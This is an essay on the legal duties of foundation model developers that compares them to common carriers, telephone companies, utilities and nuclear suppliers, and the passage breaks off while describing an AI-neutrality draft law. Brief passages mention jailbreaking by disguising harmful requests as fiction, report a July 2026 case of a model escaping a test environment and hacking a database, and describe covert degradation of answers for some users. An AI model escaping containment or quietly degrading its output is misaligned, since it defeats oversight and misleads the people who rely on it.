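# Carrier, product maker or something in between: the legal duties of foundation model developers

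## How a foundation model reaches its users, and the legal terms that matter

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on a broad range of data, much of it text from the internet, and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. Earlier commercial AI was mostly narrow, so a model that steered a car could do nothing else. A foundation model can explain a tax form, write software or act as a sales agent, and the company that trained it often cannot know which of these uses a given customer intends.

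One company trains a foundation model, thousands of businesses build products on it, and millions of people use those products. When someone gets hurt, it is unclear who should pay. Lawyers and legislators have mostly compared developers to older industries. On one view, a developer resembles a railroad or a telephone company, a "common carrier" that must take everyone's traffic and is mostly not liable for its contents. On another, it resembles a manufacturer, which may choose its customers but is liable for defective products. Each label covers several legal questions.

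### From developer to user

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain with four positions. The developer creates and trains the model. The deployer adapts it for a particular purpose, typically on cloud computers, and there may be several deployers, one building on another's work. The user applies the result, either privately or in a business such as a bank. The recipient is affected by what the AI does but had no part in it, for example a customer of the bank whose payment goes astray.

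The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from Reed and colleagues. Under the Act, the provider of a system is the company that develops it, and the deployer is whoever uses it. A firm that sells an app based on someone else's model is therefore a deployer in Reed and colleagues' terms, but usually the provider of a system under the Act.

One company can hold more than one position in the AI supply chain. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. Other firms hold only the public-facing position. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, gives the example of Character.AI, which offers language models through a chat platform. Such firms depend on suppliers the public never sees, but they heavily influence how people understand and use a model.

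No party in the supply chain knows everything about a model and its uses. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use the models. Deployers, who customise the model for the settings where harm happens, are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know best what they want the system for, but may not know about weaknesses that a firm upstream found months earlier, since firms tend to keep such knowledge confidential. Some risks belong to no single party because they arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's. Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who puts the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which both supplies and deploys models, funded their research, though the description of what each party knows does not depend on that conclusion.

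### How the model leaves the company

The route a model takes to its users largely determines what each party can see or change. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the routes in some detail.

Most commonly, at least for the most capable models, the developer does not give customers the weights. People reach the model through the developer's own chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection over which another firm's software sends text and receives answers. A deployer using this route cannot open the weights, but it can write the system prompt (standing instructions for how the model should behave) and connect the model to other software. Where the developer allows it, the deployer can also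 "fine-tune" the model by training a derivative copy further on its own examples.

The developer keeps control throughout. It can monitor traffic for suspicious patterns, demand proof of a user's age or profession, retrain the model when a flaw turns up, and cut off a customer's access, including to derivative copies of the model. But it tends to lack context, so a question about lethal doses looks much the same whether a nurse or a suicidal teenager typed it.

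Users can get around these controls by "jailbreaking" models, for instance by passing off a harmful request as fiction, and Ramakrishnan cites testers at the UK AI Security Institute who found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. He still considers the protection substantial, mainly in comparison with the alternative of posting the weights online for anyone to download. Deployers can inspect, copy and alter an openly released model as they like, and anyone with modest technical skill can train the safeguards out of it. The developer cannot see how the model is then used, and cannot recall it. It may not even know the model's full capabilities at release, because outsiders often find ways to get more out of a model later. However, independent researchers can study the inner workings of an open model, which an API generally does not permit.

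Intermediate arrangements give different people different levels of access. Anthropic released one powerful recent model first to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, and then more widely. OpenAI staff, with armed security, carried the weights of its o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

A model can also do harm without being released. Developers run their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up their own AI research. This use involves no deployer or customer, and in principle the developer controls everything, but in July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. If someone stole a model's weights, the model could also be used without any terms of service.

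### A wrong dose

In a hypothetical example of an ordinary chain, a developer trains a model and sells access to it through an API. A firm buys access and builds a health-advice app. The firm writes a system prompt that sets the model up as a health adviser, puts its own name on the app and signs up subscribers. A subscriber asks the app how much of a common medicine she can safely take. The app gives a figure that is too high, and she is injured when she takes that amount.

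She has had no dealings with the developer and does not know whose model the app runs on. The developer never examined the app, and the firm never saw the model's weights. Nobody has yet established whether the wrong figure came from how the developer trained the model or how the firm set up the app.

### The legal terms

In the United States, who pays for an injury is mostly a matter of tort law, which judges developed case by case and which varies by state. It applies afterward, when the injured person sues for money.

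Negligence is the default claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the person suing must ordinarily show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of injury that courts recognise. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so people can sue without having a contract with it. Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. However, courts allow negligence claims for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

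Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Weil's textbook examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand and blasting that hits someone with rubble. Courts reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Weil, a law professor, argues for applying it to frontier AI, but whether releasing a model is that kind of activity is very much in dispute.

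Products liability is a separate body of rules for businesses that sell defective products. The Congressional Research Service classifies it as strict liability because the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. But Ramakrishnan notes that, in practice, one leading test for bad design and the rules on inadequate warnings are quite close to a test of carelessness.

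Products liability also depends on a sale or some other commercial distribution. It would not cover harm from a model that its developer only used internally or that a thief stole, and it almost certainly would not cover harm from weights that a developer gave away with no commercial motive. Negligence can in principle apply in all of these cases. American state courts have also not clearly resolved whether software counts as a "product" at all.

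Immunity, by contrast, bars a claim even against a careless defendant. The best-known example for online services is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute. *Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) explains it with a libellous letter to the editor. The victim can sue a newspaper that prints the letter, but the newspaper faces no liability if the reader posts the same letter on its online forum. Lawyers sometimes call this kind of protection conduit immunity because it shields a business from liability for what other people send through its service.

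Regulation in advance typically requires a company to test a model, document it or report incidents, and the company can break these duties even if nobody is hurt. California and New York now require developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The EU's AI Act also covers companies that build on or use these models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, and argues that some risks are easier for the model's developer to handle. For example, the developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than app firms can by each adding their own filter.

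The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which is voluntary guidance, similarly assigns each task to whoever has the information or ability to do it. Under this approach, developers should run the tests that require the training data, while downstream firms should use what the developer discloses and ask for more when they need it.

A legislature can use both regulation and liability, as the EU does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

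### Three questions inside two labels

The terms "carrier" and "product maker" raise three separate questions about a developer: whether it must serve everyone, whether it is liable for what its customers do, and whether it is liable for flaws in what it made. In the case of the wrong dose, these become whether the developer could have refused to sell access to the app firm, whether it must pay for the firm's mistakes, and whether it must pay if the error came from the model itself.

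The label "carrier" mostly concerns whom a business must serve, while "product maker" mostly concerns its responsibility for flaws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Common carriage is distorting the freight rail market* describes how the federal rail regulator ordered the railroad BNSF to ship millions of tons of coal after its contract talks with a coal company broke down. The think tank dislikes the rule, which requires a railroad to serve all customers at reasonable rates. Because the two labels concern different things, a business can be both a carrier and a product maker, or neither.

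In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) separates the decision to classify a company as a common carrier from the choice of rules to impose on it, and finds that telecommunications law has historically combined the two in many ways. American judges have argued over whether social media platforms are common carriers as though the answer would settle what a state may require of them. Reid even denies that any general law of common carriage exists. One need not accept that claim to agree that classifying a company as a carrier leaves most questions about its duties open.

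A duty to serve everyone and liability for what customers do can be combined in four ways. Telephone companies had to accept all callers and in exchange had reduced liability for what the callers said, the sort of trade Candeub calls a regulatory bargain. Section 230 gave websites the protection without the obligation and, he writes, "asked very little in return". Candeub had been co-counsel in suits against Twitter over discrimination, so he was hardly neutral, but his description of the statute is hard to fault. A printed newspaper can reject any letter it likes but is liable for the libels it prints. The remaining combination, a business that must take every customer and is also liable for whatever they do, is coherent but would be harsh, because the business could not protect itself by turning a dangerous customer away.

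Liability for what customers do is also separate from liability for product defects. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence, yet a dealer who sells a car with defective brakes can be liable for the crash. A duty to prevent misuse can also exist without a defect. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use, though nobody claimed the anthrax was defective. The immunity in Section 230 illustrates the same distinction. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that the statute shields website owners from claims over what third parties post but has no provision about software in general.

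A carmaker is liable for bad brakes but does not have to sell to everyone. Innkeepers and ferrymen in early modern England had special duties to the public and also bore heavier liability than other trades.

How a model reaches its users affects how much each legal question matters. A duty to serve is very important for an API, where the developer can refuse customers or cut them off, but hardly matters for weights that anyone can download. A developer that uses a model only internally has no customers to serve or answer for, so the only legal questions are about its own conduct.

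It can still be difficult to tell whether a particular injury came from a flaw in the model or from something the customer did. If the health-app firm had fine-tuned its copy of the model on a faulty dosage table, the firm would have caused the error. If the developer's training had left the model with a wrong figure for that medicine, the error would be a flaw in the model. But a careless system prompt might also have exposed a weakness in the model that a better prompt would have contained, in which case both the prompt and the model would have contributed to the error.

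## What the law has asked of carriers, telephone companies, power companies and reactor suppliers

### Carriers of goods

For centuries a common carrier in England had to accept anyone's goods at a reasonable price and pay for almost any loss once it had taken them. In *Off the Rails*, Ray traces both duties to the "public callings", a group of trades that included innkeepers, smiths and tailors as well as carriers. Courts treated an offer of service to the public as an implied promise to do the work carefully, so a customer could sue without a specific agreement. As negligence law grew to cover everybody, the special rules for smiths and tailors lapsed. Courts kept them for carriers and innkeepers, whose customers were often far from home or had handed their property to a stranger.

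Carriers had a duty to serve, and an English court held one liable in 1694 for refusing goods, but they could refuse on reasonable grounds. In an 1835 steamboat case, the American judge Joseph Story wrote that the owners did not have to admit passengers who broke the boat's reasonable rules, who caused disturbances or whose character was suspicious.

Lawyers usually trace carriers' liability for loss to *Coggs v. Bernard* (1703), although the defendant was not a carrier. According to Quimbee's *Coggs v. Bernard*, William Bernard promised to move some barrels of brandy from one cellar to another for free, and carelessly spilled several gallons. He argued that he owed nothing because he was unpaid and not a common carrier, but he lost because he had been careless. Chief Justice Holt used the case to set out the duties of everyone who takes charge of another person's property, and he gave common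 carriers the heaviest. They were liable for any loss or damage to the goods unless it was caused by an act of God or the king's enemies.

Carriers were held strictly liable to prevent fraud. Holt had argued two years earlier, in a case about a lost letter, that even a carrier who was robbed on the road should pay, because otherwise carriers could arrange their own robberies and the owner could never prove it. An early American court, in *Backhouse v. Sneed*, described the carrier as insuring against every accident with a human cause, and relied on an English case in which a carrier had to pay even though he had not been negligent. Strict liability made up for the owner's lack of evidence about what had happened on the journey. The woman who took the wrong dose has a similar problem because she cannot see what went on between the developer and the app firm.

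This liability depended on the activity, so a company that was liable as an insurer for goods while moving them was liable only for negligence while storing them in its warehouse. Carriers owed passengers a high degree of care but did not guarantee their safety.

Congress put a version of the rule for goods into federal law with the Carmack Amendment of 1906. A shipment often crossed several railroads, and the owner of damaged goods could rarely find out which one had damaged them. The amendment made the first railroad liable to the owner for damage anywhere on the route and let it recover the money from the railroad at fault. The owner has to show only that the goods left in good condition, that they arrived damaged, and how much the damage cost. To avoid liability, the railroad must prove both that it took care and that the damage came from one of a few recognised causes, such as an act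 of God or a mistake by the shipper. In *Missouri Pacific v. Elmore & Stahl* (1964), a jury found that a railroad had carried a load of honeydew melons without negligence. The Supreme Court still held the railroad liable because it had not proved that the melons had spoiled by themselves. Shippers can get a lower rate by declaring a value for their goods, but then they cannot recover more than that value.

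Being a carrier of goods therefore increased a business's liability and also imposed a duty to serve. Carriers had to pay for losses caused by thieves and other strangers, which is more than negligence law normally requires. They were not liable for everything their customers did, since a shipper who packed china badly bore the loss.

### Telegraph and telephone companies

Telegraph companies garbled some messages and accurately delivered others that were libellous. Courts at first treated a late telegram much like a late parcel. In 1859 California's Supreme Court made a telegraph company pay a creditor whose claim on a bankrupt firm arrived 23 hours late, after other creditors had taken the assets.

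Other courts rejected the comparison between telegraph companies and carriers. In an 1866 New York case, an order for $700 of gold had been changed to $7,000 in transmission. The court refused to apply the carriers' rule because a telegraph company holds nothing that it could steal. The US Supreme Court agreed in *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), in which a one-letter error in a coded telegram had cost a wool dealer more than $20,000. The Court held that telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike but did not insure the messages. They were liable only for negligence, and a condition on the message form could limit even that liability. Because the wool dealer had not paid extra to have the message repeated back as a check, he could recover only the price of the telegram, $1.15.

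Ray regards *Primrose* as the clearest proof that one of the carrier's two duties can apply without the other. The law had imposed heavy liability to stop carriers from stealing what they carried, which made little sense for a business that only passed on signals. The duty to serve had a different basis and survived.

Libel needed a separate rule because telegraph clerks read and re-sent every message, so courts could find that the company had taken part in publishing it. Courts gave the companies a qualified privilege, which protects a defendant unless it acted with malice or in bad faith. A federal appeals court explained in 1940 that the protection had to be broad enough for the company to serve the public quickly. Ray stresses that the duty to take everyone's messages came first and was the reason telegraph companies received the immunity. Giving some other business an immunity does not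 make it a common carrier.

Telephone companies got even more protection. The leading case is *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. Donald Jackson used his weekly Buffalo radio broadcast to urge listeners to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Jackson played the recording on equipment leased from the telephone company. Anderson took the company a letter from county officials, who had no record of him as a father in any such case. An area manager listened to the recording and said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but Jackson carried on and added new accusations.

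Anderson sued the company and lost. Judge Gabrielli, in a concurring opinion, reasoned that a person publishes a libel only if they have "a direct hand" in spreading it, and the company had merely supplied a machine. Its staff, unlike telegraph clerks, did nothing to prepare or pass on the message. He thought it irrelevant that the company knew about the recording. He wrote that nobody would hold IBM liable for a libel typed on a leased typewriter, or Xerox for one copied on a leased photocopier, even if the companies had known about it.

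Gabrielli also pointed out that the company had to make its equipment available for any legal use. The rules on file with its regulator let it cut off a subscriber only for certain reasons, and defamation was not among them.

These two arguments protect different businesses. IBM could choose its customers, so if it is safe from liability, it must be because it played no part in the libel. The argument from compelled service protects only a business that could not have refused the customer. A telephone company can use both arguments and a telegraph company mainly the second, which is perhaps why telegraph companies received only a privilege that bad faith could defeat. A machine that composes its own answers would be a poor match for Gabrielli's typewriter, even if its operator had to serve everyone.

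In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*, the full court adopted Justice Witmer's dissent from the lower appeals court rather than Gabrielli's opinion. Like Gabrielli, Witmer concluded that the company had published nothing, but he also relied on a privilege. He noted that Anderson had conceded that many other details in the recordings were accurate, and that two ministers who knew Anderson had believed the accusations. A telephone manager who listened to the recording would have had no reliable way to tell whether it was true.

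New York applied *Anderson* to the internet a quarter-century later. *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co* (Mirmira, 2000) describes how an impostor opened accounts with Prodigy, an online service, in the name of Alex Lunney, a fifteen-year-old Boy Scout. The impostor posted two vulgar messages on a bulletin board and sent a local scoutmaster an email threatening to kill him and molest his children. Lunney sued Prodigy. In 1999 the Court of Appeals held that Prodigy, in carrying the email, was more like a telephone company than a telegraph company and so had not published it, and that the qualified privilege would have protected Prodigy even if it had. The court thought that making a provider screen millions of emails for fear of a libel suit would serve the public badly. Prodigy used software to block certain obscene words, but the court did not think this made it an editor. The court decided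 the case under New York common law and did not rule on Section 230, the federal immunity for online services.

Lunney had also claimed that Prodigy was negligent in letting a stranger open accounts in his name. According to Mirmira, one of Prodigy's own security staff had testified that it was then the only online service that did not ask for a credit card. The court rejected this claim too, reasoning that checking every applicant would be too burdensome and would expose providers to almost unlimited liability. Mirmira thought it fair to excuse Prodigy from the libel claim, since it had not known about the messages, but objected that Lunney had nobody left to sue. The objection seems sound, because the court excused Prodigy even though its own sign-up rules had helped to hide the author. In *Anderson*, everyone knew who had made the recording, so the bishop still had someone to sue after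 the court excused the telephone company.

### How filed tariffs capped damages

A tariff here is a public schedule of prices and conditions that a regulated company files with its regulator. American courts give a valid tariff the force of law. The company may not offer one customer better terms than the tariff allows, and the terms bind even customers who have never read them.

In *Primrose*, the limit on damages was a contract term printed on the form. Congress brought telegraph companies under federal rate regulation in 1910, and in *Western Union v. Esteve Brothers* (1921) the Supreme Court held that the limit now bound senders even if they had not agreed to it, because it was part of the price. A company that charges everyone the same for an ordinary telegram cannot collect more from a sender whose message is very valuable, unless it also offers a more expensive class of service with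 more protection, as Western Union did.

Telephone companies filed similar terms. In one New York case, Verizon argued that a suit should be dismissed because its tariff excluded liability except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the plaintiff had alleged only ordinary negligence. The Federal Communications Commission ended tariffs for most domestic long-distance service in 2001, and companies have since relied on liability limits in their customer contracts.

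The privilege in *Anderson* covers other people's words, while a liability limit filed in a tariff protects the company from the consequences of its own mistakes, including ones it could easily have prevented. In exchange, a regulator reviews the terms and the price. A company that sets its own prices and writes its own terms of service can copy the wording of such a limit, but its terms and prices don't get that review.

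### Electricity before and after the meter

Electric utilities generally have to serve everyone in their territory. They are not normally liable for what customers do with the current, or for a fault in a customer's own wiring, unless they knew of the danger and kept supplying power. Liability has been harder to settle when the electricity itself is faulty, for example when a surge burns down a house. If electricity counts as a product, the householder may not have to prove that the utility was careless.

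Many American courts treat electricity as a service until it passes the customer's meter and as a product after that. Someone whose ladder touches an overhead power line therefore has to prove that the utility was negligent. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, described this in 1998 as the majority position. There is some reason to make the distinction at the meter. Current in an overhead line is still under the utility's control and at a voltage too high to use at home, whereas past the meter the customer has bought the current and has no means of inspecting it.

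The leading case for treating electricity as a product is *Ransome v. Wisconsin Electric Power* (1979). Current at far more than household voltage had entered a family's home and caused a fire. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed strict liability, reasoning that people can make, confine, transport and sell electricity much as they do other goods. A California appeals court took the same view in *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), for electricity that had reached the customer's premises.

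Ohio's Supreme Court disagreed in *Otte v. Dayton Power & Light* (1988), where dairy farmers claimed that stray voltage from the power system had harmed their cows. The court held that electricity was not a product under strict liability law, reasoning that customers pay to use a service over time rather than to buy individual items. The farmers could still sue for negligence.

The Wisconsin and Ohio courts disagreed about whether selling electricity was enough like selling goods for the reasons behind strict liability to apply, a question that the physical nature of electricity could not settle. The American Law Institute adopted a similar test, under which electricity counts as a product when its distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of physical goods. Under this test, one business could provide a service at one stage and a product at another.

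Utilities are also partly protected from liability for blackouts. Their tariffs commonly exclude damages for interruptions unless the company was grossly negligent, and courts have sometimes gone further. During the 1977 New York City blackout, which left millions of people without power, a 77-year-old tenant named Julius Strauss fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building. Another case had already established that the utility, Consolidated Edison, caused the blackout through gross negligence. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's Court of Appeals still dismissed his claim against the utility, even though such injuries were a predictable result of a blackout. Strauss had a contract with the utility for his own flat, but his landlord bought the power for the stairs. The court feared that liability to everyone hurt in the blackout would have no manageable limit, so it restricted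 liability to those with a contract for the power that failed.

### Nuclear power

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for an accident and bar victims from suing anyone else, including the company that designed the reactor. This rule, known as "channelling", applies even if a supplier's defective part caused the accident. The operator can recover money only from a supplier whose written contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. The conventions also require operators to carry insurance and allow countries to cap the amount an operator owes.

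The United States reaches a similar result by different means. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can in principle still sue a reactor supplier under state law, but the insurance and indemnity that the operator must arrange cover anyone who is liable, so the supplier does not have to pay. Operators buy private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator of a large reactor in the country has to contribute. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. After a sufficiently serious accident, defendants give up the defence that they were not at fault.

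Congress passed the Act because private companies would not otherwise build reactors. In the 1950s, General Electric and other manufacturers had told Congress that they could not risk their businesses on an accident that no insurer would fully cover. Channelling also means that only one company has to buy insurance. Without it, every parts supplier might need its own policy for the same accident. Victims also do not have to work out whose component failed. The drawback is that a supplier has less to lose from a defect, so its incentive to find one depends more on regulators, customers and its reputation.

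A country can place all liability for a nuclear accident on the reactor's operator without capping it. Japan did so in a 1961 statute. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, faced unlimited liability and needed enormous state support to pay. A Tokyo court rejected a suit against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, because the statute made only the operator liable.

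India departed from the international pattern with its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010. Many Indians thought that the American owner of the Bhopal pesticide plant, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, had paid too little, and legislators did not want the same to happen with foreign reactor makers. The Act made the operator strictly liable to victims, up to 15 billion rupees. But section 17(b) let the operator reclaim what it had paid from a supplier whose equipment had "patent or latent defects" or whose services were substandard, even if the contract provided for no such claim. Another section left open the possibility of victims suing suppliers under other laws.

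General Electric refused to sell reactors on those terms, and no American or French company built one in India while the law stood, even though agreements had set aside sites for them. Some Indian component makers were also wary. The government tried to reassure suppliers with rules that limited the operator's claim and, from 2015, an insurance pool that covered them. Russia's state nuclear company kept building at Kudankulam in southern India, backed by a government that could absorb the risk.

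In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act to replace the 2010 law. The new act drops the operator's claim for defective equipment and returns to the international rule, under which the operator has a claim only if the contract provides for one or someone intended the damage.

The Indian episode is decent evidence that supplier liability keeps suppliers away, since companies openly gave the law as their reason and the government eventually changed it. It is often taken as proof, but it does not show how much difference the law made by itself, because the Fukushima accident, local protests, high prices and the 2017 bankruptcy of the American reactor maker Westinghouse also hindered the same projects. The Russian projects also suggest that a company may be able to accept liability even when it says it cannot.

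### What makes a business a common carrier

Power companies and telephone companies both have to serve the public, but only some lawyers would call both common carriers. The definition was disputed again after Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 restricting social media platforms' power to remove users and posts. The states defended the laws partly by calling the platforms common carriers, and federal appeals courts disagreed about the label. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts in 2024, and the majority did not mention common carriage.

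In *What's in a Name?*, Yoo (2024) tests five proposed definitions of a carrier and rejects four. The oldest of the four is that the business be "affected with a public interest", a phrase the Supreme Court used in 1876 to let Illinois regulate grain elevators. The Court abandoned this test in 1934, and Yoo notes that it would logically cover food and clothing. Monopoly fails as a definition because inns and taxis had duties to serve despite having competitors. Being in transport or communications also fails, since broadcasters are not carriers and Congress lifted the duty to serve from various transport businesses. Yoo also rejects the idea that a business becomes a carrier by accepting government favours.

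The remaining definition is "holding out", under which a carrier is a business that offers to serve everyone without bargaining individually. On this view, the duty to serve is a duty to keep a promise that the business chose to make. A business can avoid the duty by making no such offer, and Yoo accepts that a platform avoids it by deciding case by case what to carry.

Reid thinks this makes the test circular. A carrier must not discriminate, but a business that discriminates is not holding itself out to everyone and so is not a carrier, which means the rule would bind only businesses that already obey it. Judges faced this problem with 2015 federal rules that barred internet providers from blocking lawful websites. One judge who supported the rules wrote that they did not apply to a provider that openly sold a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, replied that the rules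 amounted to no more than a ban on false advertising. Reid concedes that the loophole mattered less in practice, because no provider had publicly said it wanted to sell filtered access and customers would probably have been furious.

The old inn cases suggest a partial answer to Reid's point about circularity. An innkeeper who hung out a sign and then turned away one traveller had made the offer to everyone, and the traveller could sue. Circularity is therefore a problem mainly for businesses that announce in advance whom they will refuse, but these include any company with published terms of use.

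Ray argues that no single test will work because the law developed along two lines. One covered businesses that held themselves out to carry goods or passengers. They had the duty to serve and, for goods, the insurer's liability. The other covered businesses that used a power or privilege belonging to the state, such as a legal monopoly or the right to run wires over other people's land. They had a duty to serve but no special liability for loss. Railroads fell under both lines. Telegraph and telephone companies fell only under the second, which would explain *Primrose*.

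Ray and Yoo disagree about whether a franchise, or the power to take land, is enough to make a business a carrier. Yoo writes that courts have routinely refused to treat either as enough, and that any bargain to take on a carrier's duties in return for such a benefit must be explicit when the business accepts it. Ray cites cases to the contrary. In 1810 an English court made a dock company charge reasonable rates because it had the only warehouses in which merchants could lawfully store imported wine. In 1881 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a telegraph company took on a duty to transmit everyone's messages by accepting the power to take land, though the statute did not explicitly state that duty.

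Ray's evidence on the nineteenth-century history seems stronger, because those courts gave the privilege as their reason. But Yoo is mostly asking whether a legislature can impose a duty today on a company that accepted a benefit years ago without one, and Ray's cases do not refute his doubts about that. Ray's scheme is also less neat than it first appears. Ray explains part of *Primrose* by calling telegraph companies "public accommodations", meaning businesses open to the public, but says elsewhere that such businesses had a duty to serve only where a statute created one.

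Reid would stop searching for a definition and ask what problem a rule is meant to solve for each service. The history supports that approach, at least on liability. Railroads and telephone companies had the same duty to serve, but railroads had to insure the goods they carried and even had to accept dangerous chemicals, while telephone companies could exclude liability for ordinary carelessness. The table compares the usual American position for each industry, except where it refers to the nuclear conventions.

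| Industry | Duty to serve | Liability for what users do | Liability for its own failures | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of goods | Yes, with reasonable exceptions | None for losses that the shipper causes | Near-strict liability for loss of or damage to the goods | The declared value, if the shipper accepts one for a lower rate |
| Telegraph companies | Yes | None for libel without malice or bad faith | Negligence | Conditions on the message form, later filed tariffs |
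| Telephone companies | Yes, for any legal use | None for libel in New York, even after a complaint | Often only gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Filed tariffs, now often contracts |
| Electric utilities | Yes, within their territory | None for a customer's faulty wiring, unless the utility knew of the danger | Negligence before the meter; strict liability after it in many states | Tariff limits on damages for blackouts |
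| Nuclear plant operators | Only if they are also utilities | Not a separate question | Strict liability under the conventions, including for a supplier's defects | About $16 billion in the US; varies elsewhere, with no cap in Japan |
| Reactor suppliers | No | None towards the public under the conventions | None towards the public under the conventions; in the US the operator's cover pays | Not needed where the operator bears the liability |

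## The case for making developers serve all customers on equal terms

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a federal law that would bar foundation model developers from discriminating unreasonably among the businesses that buy access to their models, which is one of the old duties of carriers. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not favour some websites' traffic over others'. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, published the proposal in January 2026.

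### Suppliers that compete with their customers

The economic argument begins with the cost of building a model. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and finds that a few large firms dominate each of the first three. A developer has to pay for data and enormous computing power before its first sale, but answering each additional question costs very little. A company with many customers can therefore spread its upfront costs over more sales than a newcomer can. Its lead may also grow because its customers' use of the model can supply data for improving the next version. Narechania and Sitaraman expect only one or a few foundation models to survive for many types of application.

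Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell applications as well as access to their models. A developer that sells both can gain when a customer's competing product gets worse. It could charge the customer more than it charges its own application team, hold back its newest model, or refuse to sell at all. It could also copy a customer's successful product, as several software firms have accused Amazon's cloud business of doing. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that investors will then stop funding startups whose products a big supplier might imitate.

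Investments create similar conflicts. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that no law stops OpenAI from favoring Harvey over its competitors, though they do not allege that it has. They cite an example from the cloud business, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large provider had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to supply a developer it had partnered with.

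### What happened to Windsurf

The main example in *AI Neutrality* is Windsurf, a company whose software uses AI models to write and edit code. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Many Windsurf users relied on Claude, the model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code.

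On 5 May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed on a takeover. About four weeks later, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It could still get some capacity from other suppliers, but not enough to meet demand, so it stopped offering those models directly to users on free plans and trials. It also cut the price of using Google's Gemini. Some frustrated users left for competing products.

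Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons at a conference on 5 June. He said that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that the company wanted to serve customers who would stay with it. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power. Ramzanali and Rajan think that helping Claude Code was a further incentive.

The shortage was probably real, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Anthropic later struggled with capacity for months. But a shortage explains only why Anthropic had to turn a customer away, and Kaplan's remark about OpenAI explains why that customer was Windsurf. The Claude Code motive is plausible, but nobody has produced direct evidence for it, and the timing fits the news of the takeover better.

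OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders. Days later Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf had lost some customers because of Anthropic's decision, but it was using Claude again within months. By November its customers could choose from more than 20 models, and the default was based on Claude.

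Anthropic has since restricted other competitors. In January 2026 the press reported that it had curtailed the use of Claude by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which was a customer of the coding tool Cursor, itself a customer of Anthropic. Later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on using it to build competing language models. Ng, a computer scientist who used to work at Google Brain, writes in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research. After a backlash it began telling them, but kept the restriction. Anthropic argued that it was unsafe to let others make these advances, but Ng thought this argument "rang hollow".

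### What the draft law would require

Ramzanali and Rajan attach a draft statute to their proposal. Its central rule comes from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which forbids telephone companies and other carriers to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably in their charges, practices or services. The draft applies those words to "similarly situated customers of foundation models". The rule covers prices, discounts, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new versions. A developer would have to follow it even when the developer owned or had invested in one of the customers.

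The draft also bans five specific practices:

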